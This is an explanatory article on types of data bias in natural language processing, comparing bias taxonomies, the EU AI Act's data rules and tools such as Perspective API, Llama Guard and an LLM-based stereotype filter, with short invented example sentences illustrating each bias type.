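# Types of data bias in natural language processing: how they are classified, overlap and interact

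## Text data, social groups and what counts as bias

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds programs to handle human language, for example to translate it or answer questions. Most of these programs now learn from examples of text instead of following hand-written rules. The text a system learns from is called its training corpus, and it can be a few thousand film reviews or a large part of the public web. People wrote most of this text for their own purposes, so it contains their opinions and slang, and far more information about some people than about others. Researchers use the term "data bias" for the problems that result. These range from an insult in a single sentence to an imbalance across millions of sentences.

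### How a system learns from text

Training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, begins with pre-training on unlabeled text. The model predicts the next word in a passage, compares its prediction with the actual word, and adjusts its internal numbers to make a better prediction next time. After enough repetitions, it learns grammar and many facts, as well as patterns of word use. If "she" nearly always follows "the nurse said that" in the corpus, predicting "she" is usually correct, so training reinforces that prediction.

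Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller dataset chosen for a task or a subject such as medicine. It costs much less than pre-training. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* that this is why most researchers fine-tune a finished model on cleaned text when they want to know whether cleaner data helps. The model in such a test has already learned from its original corpus, including the biases in it.

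A classifier has the narrower task of sorting texts into categories, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". Developers usually train it on examples that annotators have read and labelled with the category that seems right, and it learns to reproduce those decisions, including the mistakes. Developers also use classifiers to filter the corpora on which they train language models, so a labelling mistake in a small dataset can determine which texts are left out of a much larger model's training data.

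*Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a word embedding as a representation of a word or phrase as a vector, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space. Training places words that appear in similar contexts near each other, so "doctor" lands near "hospital", and "nurse" may land nearer to "she" than to "he". ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report by two international standards bodies, uses embeddings as an example of how bias passes from one system to another. Language contains a society's biases, an embedding model can amplify them, and any program that takes the vectors as input is then exposed to them.

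### Social groups and the words that name them

Anyone who looks for bias in text has to say which people it might concern. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) defines a social group as a part of the population whose members share an identity trait, which may be fixed, context-dependent or socially constructed. The characteristic that sorts people into groups, such as gender, religion or age, is called a sensitive attribute, or a "protected attribute" in the 2023 survey. Most studies divide some attributes into two groups and others into many.

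Researchers have to choose which social groups to compare. Görge and colleagues use two genders, three age bands and five religions (Buddhism, Christianity, Hinduism, Islam and Judaism). They recognise non-binary genders but leave them out to keep the work practicable and comparable with earlier studies, and they concede that their age bands are somewhat artificial. These choices are reasonable for an experiment, but they mean it cannot detect bias against Sikhs or atheists. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* acknowledges that group boundaries shift and are contested, but still uses the groups because nobody can measure a disparity between groups without naming them.

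A program can find mentions of a social group in millions of sentences by searching for identity terms, which are words that name the group or its members, such as "she" or "Muslim". Görge and colleagues exclude words that merely suggest a group. They don't count "nurse" as a term for women, for example, because that would build the stereotype into the measurement. They also exclude personal names, because "Markus" has Christian associations but a man called Markus may not be Christian. Their list of terms for young people still contains "primaries", which usually means elections in American news text.

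Searching for identity terms also finds only text *about* a group. A corpus can mention a group constantly but contain almost nothing written by its members.

### Statistical skew and harm to people

In ordinary speech "bias" is an accusation, while in statistics it is a consistent error in one direction, like that of a kitchen scale that always reads ten grams too heavy. The ISO/IEC report starts from a definition that covers both. It defines bias as a systematic difference in how certain objects, people or groups are treated compared with others, where "treatment" includes perceiving and representing as well as deciding. Bias in this sense is often harmless and sometimes necessary. A classifier that made no systematic differences would have to give every text the same label. The report's example of a neutral bias is a self-driving car that regularly mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants,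 which does not matter as long as the car avoids both equally well.

Skew and harm can therefore each occur without the other. A collection of midwifery handbooks mentions women far more often than men, with no obvious harm to anyone. A corpus full of insults can be harmful even if the insults are aimed at two groups equally often, so that there is no skew between them. ISO/IEC use a separate term, unfairness, for the possible impact on society, and illustrate the difference with hiring. A university that strongly favours qualified applicants is biased but can be fair. An employer who rejects every applicant is unbiased, but the policy is unfair to those who are qualified.

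Statistical skew often causes harm directly. Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, describe a 2023 study by Wenzel and colleagues in which voice assistants made more word errors for Black users than for white users. This skew harmed the Black participants, who were more self-conscious and had lower self-esteem than the white participants. A skew can also cause harm even when the software doesn't explicitly refer to any group. ISO/IEC give the example of a program that ranks CVs and favours years of unbroken employment, which disadvantages people who took time off to care for a relative.

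ISO/IEC define data bias by its result, as properties of the data that, if unaddressed, produce AI systems that "perform better or worse for different groups". Görge and colleagues adopt this definition for text. It is the most useful one available, but it fits text a little awkwardly because "perform" suggests error rates, and a chatbot that repeats a slur about a group may make no more errors for members of that group than for anyone else. Görge and colleagues deal with this by counting harmful language and demeaning portrayals among the consequences that matter.

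Read strictly, the definition also prevents anyone from calling a corpus biased until someone has trained a system on it and compared the results. In practice, researchers measure the corpus and presume that a model trained on it will treat groups unequally or harmfully in its outputs. Such treatment is called model bias. The distinction between data bias and model bias matters because a change in the data need not produce the matching change in the model.

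None of this vocabulary is settled. Talat and Blodgett call bias an "essentially contested" construct, meaning that people understand it in several ways, some of which conflict. Two papers that both report reducing bias may have measured different things.

### Four places where bias can sit

Suppose a town has two groups of residents, A and B, and a researcher collects text about them.

One line in the collection reads "People from group A are thieves." Any reader can see what is wrong with it, and it would be just as wrong if it were the only line in the collection.

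Suppose a different collection has 1,000 sentences, of which 900 name group A and 100 name group B. Every sentence is polite and true, so the problem is visible only by counting how many sentences name each group. A model trained on this text gets nine times as many examples of how people write about A as about B.

Another collection has 500 sentences about each group, but "engineer" occurs in 60 of the sentences about A and 3 of those about B, while "cleaner" shows the reverse pattern. A sentence such as "My neighbour from group B works as a cleaner" is ordinary and may well be accurate, and no single sentence makes a general claim about the jobs either group does. A model that learns which words occur together will still associate A with engineers and B with cleaners.

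A final example is a labelled dataset for training a classifier to detect rudeness. It contains the same friendly greeting in each group's dialect. The annotators all come from group A, and they label the greeting "polite" in their own dialect and "rude" in group B's. The texts are balanced and free of insults, so the mistake is entirely in the labels. A classifier trained on them will flag people from group B as rude when they use this greeting.

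What a researcher has to examine differs from case to case. For the insult it is an instance, meaning one unit of text judged by itself, usually a sentence. For the lopsided counts and the engineers it is the whole dataset, and for the greeting it is the label. Görge and colleagues use this object of measurement to sort sixteen types of data bias. It has practical consequences, since the detector and the remedy both depend on it:

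| Where the bias sits | What can detect it | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| In a sentence | A classifier or a list of harmful words, applied sentence by sentence | Removing the sentence |
| In how often a group is mentioned | A count of identity terms for each group | Adding text about the rarer group, or using less about the common one |
| In the words around a group | Counts of which words occur together, or distances between embeddings | Adding copies of sentences with the identity terms swapped |
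| In a label | A second look at a sample of the labels | Correcting the labels, or taking account of disagreement among annotators |

Applying the remedy for one type of bias to another gives poor results. A filter for harmful words finds nothing in the 1,000 polite sentences, so someone using it might report that the corpus is clean. Swapping identity terms in the sentence about thieves adds a second insult, against group B, which evens the counts but makes the text worse. Görge and colleagues' swapping step works only on sentences in which an earlier step found no stereotype. In the greeting example, no edit to the text would correct the error.

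Real corpora usually have several of these problems at once. ISO/IEC warn that searching for one source of bias is unlikely to uncover the others, and that removing one kind can introduce or increase another.

### What European law requires

The European Union also regulates bias in training data. Article 10 of its AI Act covers the data used to develop "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, or a safety component of one, or because Annex III to the Act lists its use. The uses listed there include biometrics and the administration of justice. Article 10 does not cover a language model that serves neither kind of purpose.

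The current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires developers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. Developers must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and have appropriate statistical properties, where applicable with regard to the people on whom the system will be used. The article therefore treats bias both as harm, in the duty to examine the data, and as skew, in the duty to make the data representative. Skew is judged against the population the system will serve, so representative data need not include equal numbers from every group.

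These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly, but developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

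The same regulation widened the permission to use sensitive personal data for detecting and correcting bias. Checking whether a system treats religious or ethnic groups differently may require knowing people's religion or ethnicity, and data protection law restricts the use of such information. A new Article 4a allows this use under strict conditions. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose, and the developer must delete the sensitive data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The permission now extends beyond high-risk systems to other AI systems and models.

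Article 10 specifies no metric or threshold. Technical standards are supposed to provide that detail. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

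## Classifying bias by origin, by harm and by what is measured

Developers who must examine their data for possible biases need a list of what to look for, but Article 10 doesn't provide one. Researchers have drawn up many such lists. Some classify biases by origin, meaning the step at which a bias entered the data or the system. Others classify them by the harm that people suffer, or by what someone has to measure to find the bias. The bias in a corpus where nurses are nearly always "she", for example, can be classified differently under each principle.

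### Where the bias came from

Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, start with a model's predictions and work backwards. They borrow from research on standardised tests the idea that a test is biased if its predictions differ systematically between groups of people who are equal on the outcome it predicts. They write Y for the true value of an outcome, Ŷ for the model's prediction and A for a human attribute such as age or gender. Predictions can be biased in two ways.

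An outcome disparity exists when the predictions for people with a given attribute differ from an ideal distribution that the researcher has chosen:

Q(Ŷ | A) ≁ P(Y | A)

Q is the distribution the model produces, P is the ideal one, and the crossed-out tilde means "is not similar to". Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a set of captioned photographs in which 58% of the captions about a person in a kitchen mention women. Models trained on these captions predicted a woman 63% of the time. If 58% is the ideal, the models overshot by five percentage points.

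An error disparity exists when a model makes larger errors for some people than for others. The error is the gap between truth and prediction, ε = |Y − Ŷ|, and the researcher compares its distribution for two groups, i and j:

Q(ε | Aᵢ) ≁ Q(ε | Aⱼ)

The best-known example is part-of-speech taggers, which label words as nouns, verbs and so on. Developers trained many of them on old *Wall Street Journal* articles written mostly by middle-aged white men, and these taggers are most accurate on text by that group.

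Shah and colleagues trace the two disparities to four origins. Selection bias arises when the people who wrote the training text differ from the people whose text the model will process, as with the newspaper articles. Label bias arises when labels are wrong in a way that depends on the group, for instance because annotators misjudge a dialect. Semantic bias consists of unwanted associations in embeddings. Overamplification happens during training, when a model turns a small difference in the data into a larger one, as in the increase from 58% to 63%.

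In this scheme, the nurse corpus is a case of semantic bias. Shah and colleagues give the example of texts that mention male doctors and female nurses more often than female doctors and male nurses. They distinguish this from selection bias because the imbalance is in how words appear in context, not only in who wrote the texts. A corpus with equal numbers of male and female authors could have the same problem.

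Whether the nurse corpus leads to an outcome disparity depends on the ideal. Suppose that 90% of its nurses are "she", that 90% of the country's nurses are women, and that a model trained on the corpus also uses "she" for nurses 90% of the time. A researcher whose ideal is the real workforce finds no disparity, while one whose ideal is equal shares finds a large one. Shah and colleagues leave this choice to the researcher. They acknowledge that people may not agree on an ideal, and suggest that agreeing on a direction can be enough, such as moving towards equal use of "he" and "she" for computer scientists. Their formula requires researchers to state their value judgement but doesn't help them make it.

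Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021), in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing*, keep the four origins and add research design, meaning the choices researchers make about what to study. They point out that most NLP research deals with English, partly because English data is easy to get, and that this research then produces more English data. Inspecting a single dataset would not reveal this pattern. Their list is short enough to remember, which may be why others still use it. For example, *An LLM-based methodology for the automatic detection of bias*, which concerns a corpus called DuoWikiBias, introduces the subject with a matching five-part scheme. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) objects that the list leaves out several known biases.

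Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, cover machine learning in general. They follow a system from the world that produced its data to the people who use it, and their revised version of 2021 names seven biases along the way. The three schemes line up roughly as follows:

| Where the bias enters | Shah and colleagues | Hovy and Prabhumoye | Suresh and Guttag |
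|---|---|---|---|
| The world | – | – | Historical bias |
| The choice of data | Selection bias | Data | Representation bias |
| The labels | Label bias | Annotation | Measurement bias |
| The word vectors | Semantic bias | Input representations | – |
| Training | Overamplification | Models | Aggregation bias, learning bias |
| Testing | – | – | Evaluation bias |
| Use | – | – | Deployment bias |
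| The choice of what to study | – | Research design | – |

Historical bias comes from the world itself, so it remains even when sampling and measurement are perfect. Aggregation bias arises when one model serves groups for whom the same input means different things. Learning bias comes from a training choice that widens gaps in performance, such as compressing a model so that it keeps common cases but loses rare ones. Evaluation bias comes from an unrepresentative test set, and deployment bias comes from using a system for something other than its intended purpose. Learning bias was added after the earlier text of the framework, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), which had only six categories. Hovy and Prabhumoye criticised the framework for neglecting modelling.

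Suresh and Guttag classify almost the same example as the nurse corpus, the association of "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men in embeddings, as historical bias. An embedding model trained on text from one decade reflects that decade's attitudes. So even people who classify bias by origin disagree about whether the problem lies in the vectors or in society.

Sorting bias by origin is useful because the remedy often depends on it. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, which the data lacked, and the model improves. A colleague's model, which predicts from CVs whether candidates are suitable, has a similar problem and favours men. He adds more women's CVs, but nothing changes because the training labels are ratings by people who rated women lower. The same reasoning suggests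 that adding more text of the same kind to the nurse corpus would be useless, but oversampling text about male nurses might work.

Classifying bias by origin requires knowing the history of the data. Shah and colleagues note that developers often use pretrained embeddings without access to the text behind them. Hovy and Prabhumoye acknowledge that selection bias and label bias usually interact and are hard to tell apart. The origin of a bias is also a poor guide to its consequences. For example, the term "selection bias" applies both to a grammar checker that mishandles teenagers' verbs and to a medical chatbot that misinterprets their symptoms, though the chatbot's errors could do more harm.

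### The harm to people

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* sorts biases by the harm they cause. Its two main classes are representational harms, which are demeaning or subordinating attitudes towards a social group, and allocational harms, which are unequal shares of resources or opportunities.

The survey lists seven representational harms. Derogatory language consists of slurs and insults, while toxicity attacks or threatens a group or incites hatred against it. Stereotyping attaches a negative, supposedly fixed trait to a group. Misrepresentation generalises to a whole group from an incomplete picture of it, as when a chatbot answers "I'm an autistic dad" with "I'm sorry to hear that". Erasure makes a group's language or experience invisible. Exclusionary norms treat the dominant group as the normal case, as in the phrase "both genders", which leaves out non-binary people. An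 example of the seventh harm, disparate system performance, is software that fails to recognise African-American English as English more often than it fails with standard American English.

The two allocational harms are direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is worse treatment explicitly because of a person's group. Indirect discrimination is worse treatment under a rule that looks neutral but relies on a proxy for the group, as a postcode can be for race.

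The harm category for the nurse corpus depends on what a model trained on it does. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", and Hovy and Prabhumoye describe a translation program that turns a Turkish sentence about a doctor and a nurse into "He is a doctor, she is a nurse". The harm in that case is an exclusionary norm. If an employer's software ranked men lower for nursing jobs, the harm would be discrimination. The association itself doesn't meet the survey's definition of stereotyping, which requires something negative, because there is nothing bad about being a nurse.

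Classifying bias by harm shows why it matters and to whom, which word counts can't show. It is much less useful for repairing a dataset, because the same harm can have different causes. "Erasure", for example, covers cases where a group's experience disappears because nobody collected its texts, because a filter deleted them or because the model ignores rare patterns. According to the survey, its harms are also neither mutually exclusive nor independent, since a demeaning portrayal can lead to unequal treatment.

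*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) combines the two principles by giving each bias in a toxicity classifier a source and a target. The sources are sampling, wording and annotation. Sampling matters because harmful posts are rare, at most 3% of tweets by one estimate, so dataset builders search for likely keywords and end up with an unrepresentative sample. The targets are race, gender and "psychographic" traits such as political affiliation. If a classifier flags harmless posts in African-American English because annotators misread such posts, the source of the bias is annotation and the target is race.

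A developer can use this double label to decide where to look and whose results to check. But the target identifies only the group affected, not the type of harm, so "racial bias" covers both a slur and an unjustly deleted post. For the nurse corpus, which has no toxicity labels, the scheme identifies little more than gender as the target.

### The object of measurement

Görge and colleagues sort sixteen types of bias by what is measured, rather than by how the bias arose or what it does to people. They present the types as a set of examples that others can extend.

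| Examine | Type | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| An instance | Hate speech and toxicity | Offensive language that attacks or threatens a social group, or incites hatred or violence against it |
| An instance | Derogatory language | Slurs, insults and other words that demean a group |
| An instance | Exclusionary norms | Wording that treats the dominant group as normal and leaves out or devalues others |
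| An instance | Erasure | Omission or invisibility of a group's language and experience |
| An instance | Prejudice | A negative emotional judgement of a group and its members |
| An instance | Explicit stereotypes | Beliefs and expectations about a group's probable traits and behaviour |
| The dataset | Embedding bias | An unwanted association between embeddings |
| The dataset | Implicit stereotypes | Associations between a group and an attribute that no individual sentence states |
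| The dataset | Lexical bias | A stronger link between the words of a topic, such as family, and one group than other groups |
| The dataset | Population bias | A mismatch between the data and the target population |
| The dataset | Representation bias | Unequal representation of social groups, with too much about some and too little about others |
| The dataset | Coverage bias | Unequal visibility of topics or entities, in quantity or quality |
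| The dataset | Content production bias | Differences in structure, vocabulary, meaning and grammar between the texts that users write |
| The dataset | Temporal bias | Data from an earlier period |
| The dataset | Language bias | Dominance of languages with plentiful digital resources |
| A label | Label bias | Inaccurate or inadequate labels |

The level of a bias depends on how much text someone has to read to detect it, not on the size of the unit that carries it, so words can show bias at two of these levels. A slur is biased at the instance level because it is offensive in the sentence where it appears. The word "family" is evidence of bias only at the dataset level, if it occurs far more often near "she" than near "he".

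Checking the nurse corpus one instance at a time reveals no bias, because "The nurse said she was tired" expresses no belief about women. The bias appears in the dataset as a whole. Counting how often "nurse" occurs with each pronoun reveals an implicit stereotype, and measuring distances between word embeddings trained on the corpus reveals embedding bias. The corpus may still have no representation bias, since it may mention men and women equally often overall.

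An auditor can make this diagnosis from the corpus alone, without knowing who wrote it or what it will be used for. Classifying bias by what is measured is therefore the most practical of the three principles for work on training data. It also suits large web corpora, whose history nobody fully knows.

A count can show that 90% of the nurses in a dataset are "she", however, without showing whether that figure is accurate or whether it would be acceptable even if accurate. Görge and colleagues leave harm to be assessed at a later stage, in the outputs of the trained model. Their list also omits biases that arise after the data is complete, such as overamplification and deployment bias.

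Görge and colleagues' list also re-sorts concepts from the classifications by origin and by harm. Temporal bias describes where data came from, while the definitions of toxicity, derogatory language, exclusionary norms and erasure come almost unchanged from the harms in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*. Erasure fits the list poorly. A single sentence can dismiss a group's experience, as in the survey's example of answering "Black lives matter" with "All lives matter", but when a corpus never mentions a group, there is no sentence to examine.

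### One term, several meanings

These taxonomies use some of the same terms with different meanings. "Representation bias" is the most confusing example, because "representation" can mean either a group's share of a sample or the vector that stands for a word inside a model. Görge and colleagues use the first sense. Elsafoury and Abercrombie (2023), in *On the Origins of Bias in NLP*, use the second. They define representation bias as the stereotypes that a language model encodes during pre-training, and also call it "intrinsic bias" or "semantic bias".

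Suppose a corpus has 5,000 sentences about women and 5,000 about men, and every nurse in it is a woman. The corpus has no representation bias by Görge and colleagues' definition, but a model that learned from it to link nurses with women would have representation bias as Elsafoury and Abercrombie define it. Adding 5,000 sentences about men's football would give the corpus representation bias in the first sense, but may leave the link between women and nursing unchanged. Two teams using these different definitions could therefore correctly report opposite results on the same data.

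Suresh and Guttag add a third meaning, in which the sample contains too little data about a group, so the model performs poorly for it. This can happen even when the sample matches the population. If pregnant people make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, a representative medical dataset of that age group will contain few of them, and a model will probably be less reliable for them.

Other terms are nearly as slippery:

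- "Lexical bias" in Görge and colleagues' list links the words of a topic to a social group. Garg and colleagues use it for links between words and toxicity labels, which may involve no group at all.
- "Toxic" language, for Görge and colleagues, attacks a social group. Garg and colleagues include anything rude or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion, so a personal insult with no reference to a group counts.
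- "Stereotype" has to be negative in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*. Görge and colleagues include any belief about a group's likely traits, so "women are caring" qualifies.
- "Measurement bias" is one of the names that Görge and colleagues list for label bias. Suresh and Guttag also apply it to a model's inputs, such as a credit score that stands in for creditworthiness.

The names for poor sampling are especially confusing. When Görge and colleagues matched their bias types to terms in earlier work, they placed "sampling bias" under population bias, "sample selection bias" under representation bias and "selection bias" under content production bias. A reader who treats these terms as synonyms will conflate three different types of bias.

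### Papers that leave "bias" undefined

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in systems for written language and found that many never explain what they mean by "bias". They call the analysis of bias "inherently normative", meaning that it rests on judgements about which behaviour is good and which is harmful. Yet 32% of the papers had no apparent ethical motivation and often addressed only accuracy, and 16% gave a vague motivation or none.

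Their main illustration is the term "racial bias". Some researchers use it when names common among African Americans lie nearer to unpleasant words in an embedding. Others use it when such names change a program's score for the emotion in a sentence, or when a toxicity detector rates African-American English as more offensive. The first two uses concern text about people, and the third concerns text that people write. The harms also differ, but the papers treat all three as obviously the same problem.

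Blodgett and colleagues also compared the papers' stated motivations with what they measured. Thirty papers cited allocational harms, such as unfair hiring, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. This mismatch was especially common in work on embeddings, where researchers would justify measuring stereotypes by their possible effect on software that screens CVs, but not test any such software. Blodgett and colleagues argue that demeaning portrayals are harmful in their own right, so research on them does not need to be justified by effects on hiring.

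"Language (Technology) is Power" recommends that researchers draw on work outside NLP about language and social hierarchies. It also recommends that they state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why, and that they engage with the communities concerned to study how language technology affects people's lives.

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* responds most directly to the demand for explicit statements. It ties social bias to "historical and structural power asymmetries", and defines each harm with an example. But it uses "bias" loosely elsewhere, because the papers it surveys define the term in different ways or not at all. Many researchers weren't using a vocabulary for harms, although one was available. In 2025, Görge and colleagues still complain of missing and inconsistent definitions. They define every type of bias, which makes results easier to compare,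 but several of their types don't specify who is harmed. For example, "Data from an earlier period" describes a corpus, and researchers who use the label still have to explain whom old text harms and how.

Elsafoury and Abercrombie follow the recommendation to look beyond NLP. They trace the usual origins of bias to the history of racism, sexism and homophobia, and to failings in the technology industry such as a lack of diversity and accountability. Their account shows that selection bias has social causes and is not just a sampling accident. It works less well as a classification, because they cite a lack of social or historical context as a cause of every origin they discuss, so that cause cannot be used to distinguish one type from another.

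The third recommendation concerns how researchers work, so no taxonomy can satisfy it. Suresh and Guttag give an example of such work, in which Patton and colleagues studied Twitter posts by young people involved with gangs in Chicago and hired people from the community to interpret them. Some phrases that would have looked aggressive elsewhere turned out to be lyrics by a local rapper.

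## Harmful content in single sentences

Six of the sixteen types in Görge and colleagues' list are properties of individual instances, so a careful reader could find them by reading one sentence at a time. A corpus of millions of sentences requires software, which detects some types much better than others. A program can look up a slur, but an assumption about who counts as normal is harder to find because the sentence may not mention the people it leaves out.

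### Evidence for each type

These six invented sentences all concern old people:

| Type | Sentence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and toxicity | "Someone should beat up the pensioners who voted for this." | A call for violence against a group |
| Derogatory language | "The old geezer next door mended my bike." | The word "geezer" |
| Exclusionary norms | "Everyone can book an appointment on their phone." | The assumption that everybody owns a smartphone and can use it |
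| Erasure | "Nobody alive remembers the war." | The denial of an experience that some old people have had |
| Prejudice | "I can't stand old people." | A negative feeling about the group |
| Explicit stereotype | "Old people can't learn new software." | A belief about the group's abilities |

The bicycle sentence is derogatory language but not hate speech, because it is friendly apart from the demeaning word for the neighbour. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, makes the same distinction. Prejudice and stereotypes can also occur separately. "I can't stand old people" expresses a feeling without claiming anything about what old people are like, while the software sentence makes such a claim but could come from someone who is fond of them. A single sentence can also show several types at once.

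Exclusionary norms and erasure leave the least evidence in the wording of a sentence. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) lists exclusionary norms separately from stereotypes and toxic language, because words that reinforce a social norm can exclude people who don't fit it without attacking anyone. The phone sentence is polite and doesn't mention old people. To see the problem, a reader has to know that some people have no smartphone. For the war sentence, the reader has to know which war it was. Görge and colleagues think their method for stereotypes could also work for erasure, but they didn't test this.

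### Word lists

The simplest detector splits a sentence into words, compares each one with a list of harmful words, and flags the sentence if it finds a match. Some lists also give every word a score, so that a strong slur counts for more than a mild insult.

Searching sentences for words on a list takes little computation, and anyone can check why the program flagged a sentence. The method suits derogatory language, where the word itself is the evidence. It misses sentences such as "Old people can't learn new software", because each word is harmless on its own. It also flags dictionary entries that explain a slur and sentences in which members of the targeted group use the slur with pride.

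### Perspective API and Llama Guard

Trained classifiers can take combinations of words into account. The best known is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it (*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, 2026).

Perspective scores a short text between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as threat, insult and "identity attack". The scores come from neural networks that Jigsaw trained on forum comments. A researcher picks a threshold, such as 0.7, and treats any text with a higher toxicity score as toxic.

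Jigsaw uses "toxic" broadly to include rudeness to anyone, so the toxicity score is a poor measure of hate speech, and the "identity attack" score comes closer. The training labels also don't quite match Jigsaw's definition, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make readers leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotators' instructions required only one of the two.

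The scores are also easy to misread, because Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset that was half toxic and half not. Suppose that a score of 0.7 were exactly right for such a mixture, so that 70% of texts with this score were toxic. In a corpus where only one text in a hundred is toxic, the same score would mean a probability of

(0.7 × 0.01) / (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 0.023

or about 2%. A threshold that works on a balanced test set can therefore flag mostly harmless text in a real corpus.

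Perspective scores text without information about the speaker or the conversation, which leads to many of its known errors. Hartmann and colleagues collect studies in which it flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate, but missed hate that relied on background knowledge. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Scores also vary by language, with one abusive word scoring 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi.

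Jigsaw retrained its Perspective model from time to time without version numbers. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a standard set of prompts in 2023, about 10,000 that had been scored as toxic were now scored as non-toxic, and 232 had changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by about half. Such checks will not be possible after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts as a fixed record.

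Llama Guard is a language model that Meta fine-tuned as a classifier to check both what users type into a chatbot and what the chatbot answers. According to *Llama Guard* (2023), such a system needs a taxonomy of risks, which become the classifier's categories, and guidelines that separate acceptable from unacceptable content in each category. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), the first version was built on Llama 2 and the third on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

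Developers supply the policy as part of the prompt, so they can change the definition of harm without retraining the model. Hartmann and colleagues count this as progress but note that the definition now depends on whoever writes the prompt, and that people rarely keep track of prompt versions. Stereotypes pose a more basic problem, because Llama Guard 3 covers them only within a category for slurs, hateful sentiments and calls for discrimination, and a calm remark about old people and software is none of these.

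### A language model guided by linguistic rules

*Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid, 2025) starts from the Social Category and Stereotype Communication framework (Beukeboom and Burgers, 2019), a theory of how people pass stereotypes on. According to the framework, small choices of wording make a group look like a single unit with fixed traits. "Women can't drive in the rain" does this more strongly than "She is female and can't drive in the rain" because it uses a noun and covers all women.

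Görge and colleagues built this idea into a two-step filter that considers only sentences containing an identity term. In the first step, a small language model, Qwen2.5 7B, answers six questions about the sentence. The questions include whether it names a social group, whether it expresses a belief or a factual statement, and whether the information concerns the group's behaviour or traits. The last question is whether the sentence contains a stereotype.

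This first pass is meant to miss as little as possible, and it uses a broad definition of a stereotype. One worked example in the prompt is a sentence about women in science who have to fight harder than their male peers just to do their work. The prompt labels it a stereotype, though many readers would call it a description of discrimination.

In the second step a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, examines the wording of each flagged sentence. It doesn't judge how harmful the sentence is. It only fills in a form, whose main entries are these:

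| Indicator | Stronger stereotype | Weaker stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the label covers | A whole group: "women" | One person: "the girl" |
| Grammatical form of the label | A noun: "Asians" | An adjective, pronoun or name: "he" |
| Connotation of the label | Negative or positive: "female heroes" | Neutral: "the women" |
| What the sentence describes | A lasting trait: "is helpful" | A single event: "helped her mother yesterday" |
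| Wording of the description | Abstract: "is aggressive" | Concrete: "kicks him" |

A linear regression turns the form into a number:

score = β₀ + β₁A₁ + β₂A₂ + … + βₙAₙ

Each A is 1 if the sentence has a particular feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each β is the weight of that feature. The weights come from human judgements. Liu (2024) asked people to compare stereotypes in sets of four and converted their choices into a strength score for each sentence. Görge and colleagues took 142 of these sentences, filled in the form by hand, and used regression to find the weights that best reproduced the human scores. They rescaled the resulting scores to run from 0 to 1. The filter removes any sentence whose score exceeds a chosen threshold.

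In the original version, the feature with the most weight was how much of the group the label covered, and the content of the stereotype had no effect on the score. Four sentences about Black people received the same score, 0.629, because they had the same form, although one claimed that they rarely go into nature and another that they will steal anything. People scored these two sentences 0.608 and 0.680. The human scores are also imperfect, since people rated a sentence that called all Black people thugs lower than the one about nature. Görge and colleagues later added an indicator for whether the described behaviour is good or bad.

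On 483 new sentences, the original formula's scores differed from the human scores by 0.07 on average. The formula was less accurate than this suggests, because 0.07 is a fifth of the range in which nearly all the human scores lay, about 0.35 to 0.7.

### How well the two steps work

Görge and colleagues tested the filter on two small datasets. One had 237 short, simple sentences from StereoSet, a collection used to test models for stereotypes. The other had 134 sentences from Small Heap, a corpus of news, web pages and Wikipedia articles that resembles a language model's training data. They compared the filter with Llama Guard 3, Perspective's identity-attack score and ALBERT-V2, a small model that other researchers had trained to recognise stereotypes.

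| Detector | Accuracy on StereoSet | Accuracy on Small Heap | Macro F1 on Small Heap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 93.4% | 68.7% | 65.6% |
| First pass and strength score | 93.1% | 79.9% | 72.0% |
| ALBERT-V2 | 93.4% | 58.2% | 55.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 76.5% | 68.7% | 53.8% |
| Perspective, identity attack | 83.7% | 67.2% | 63.6% |

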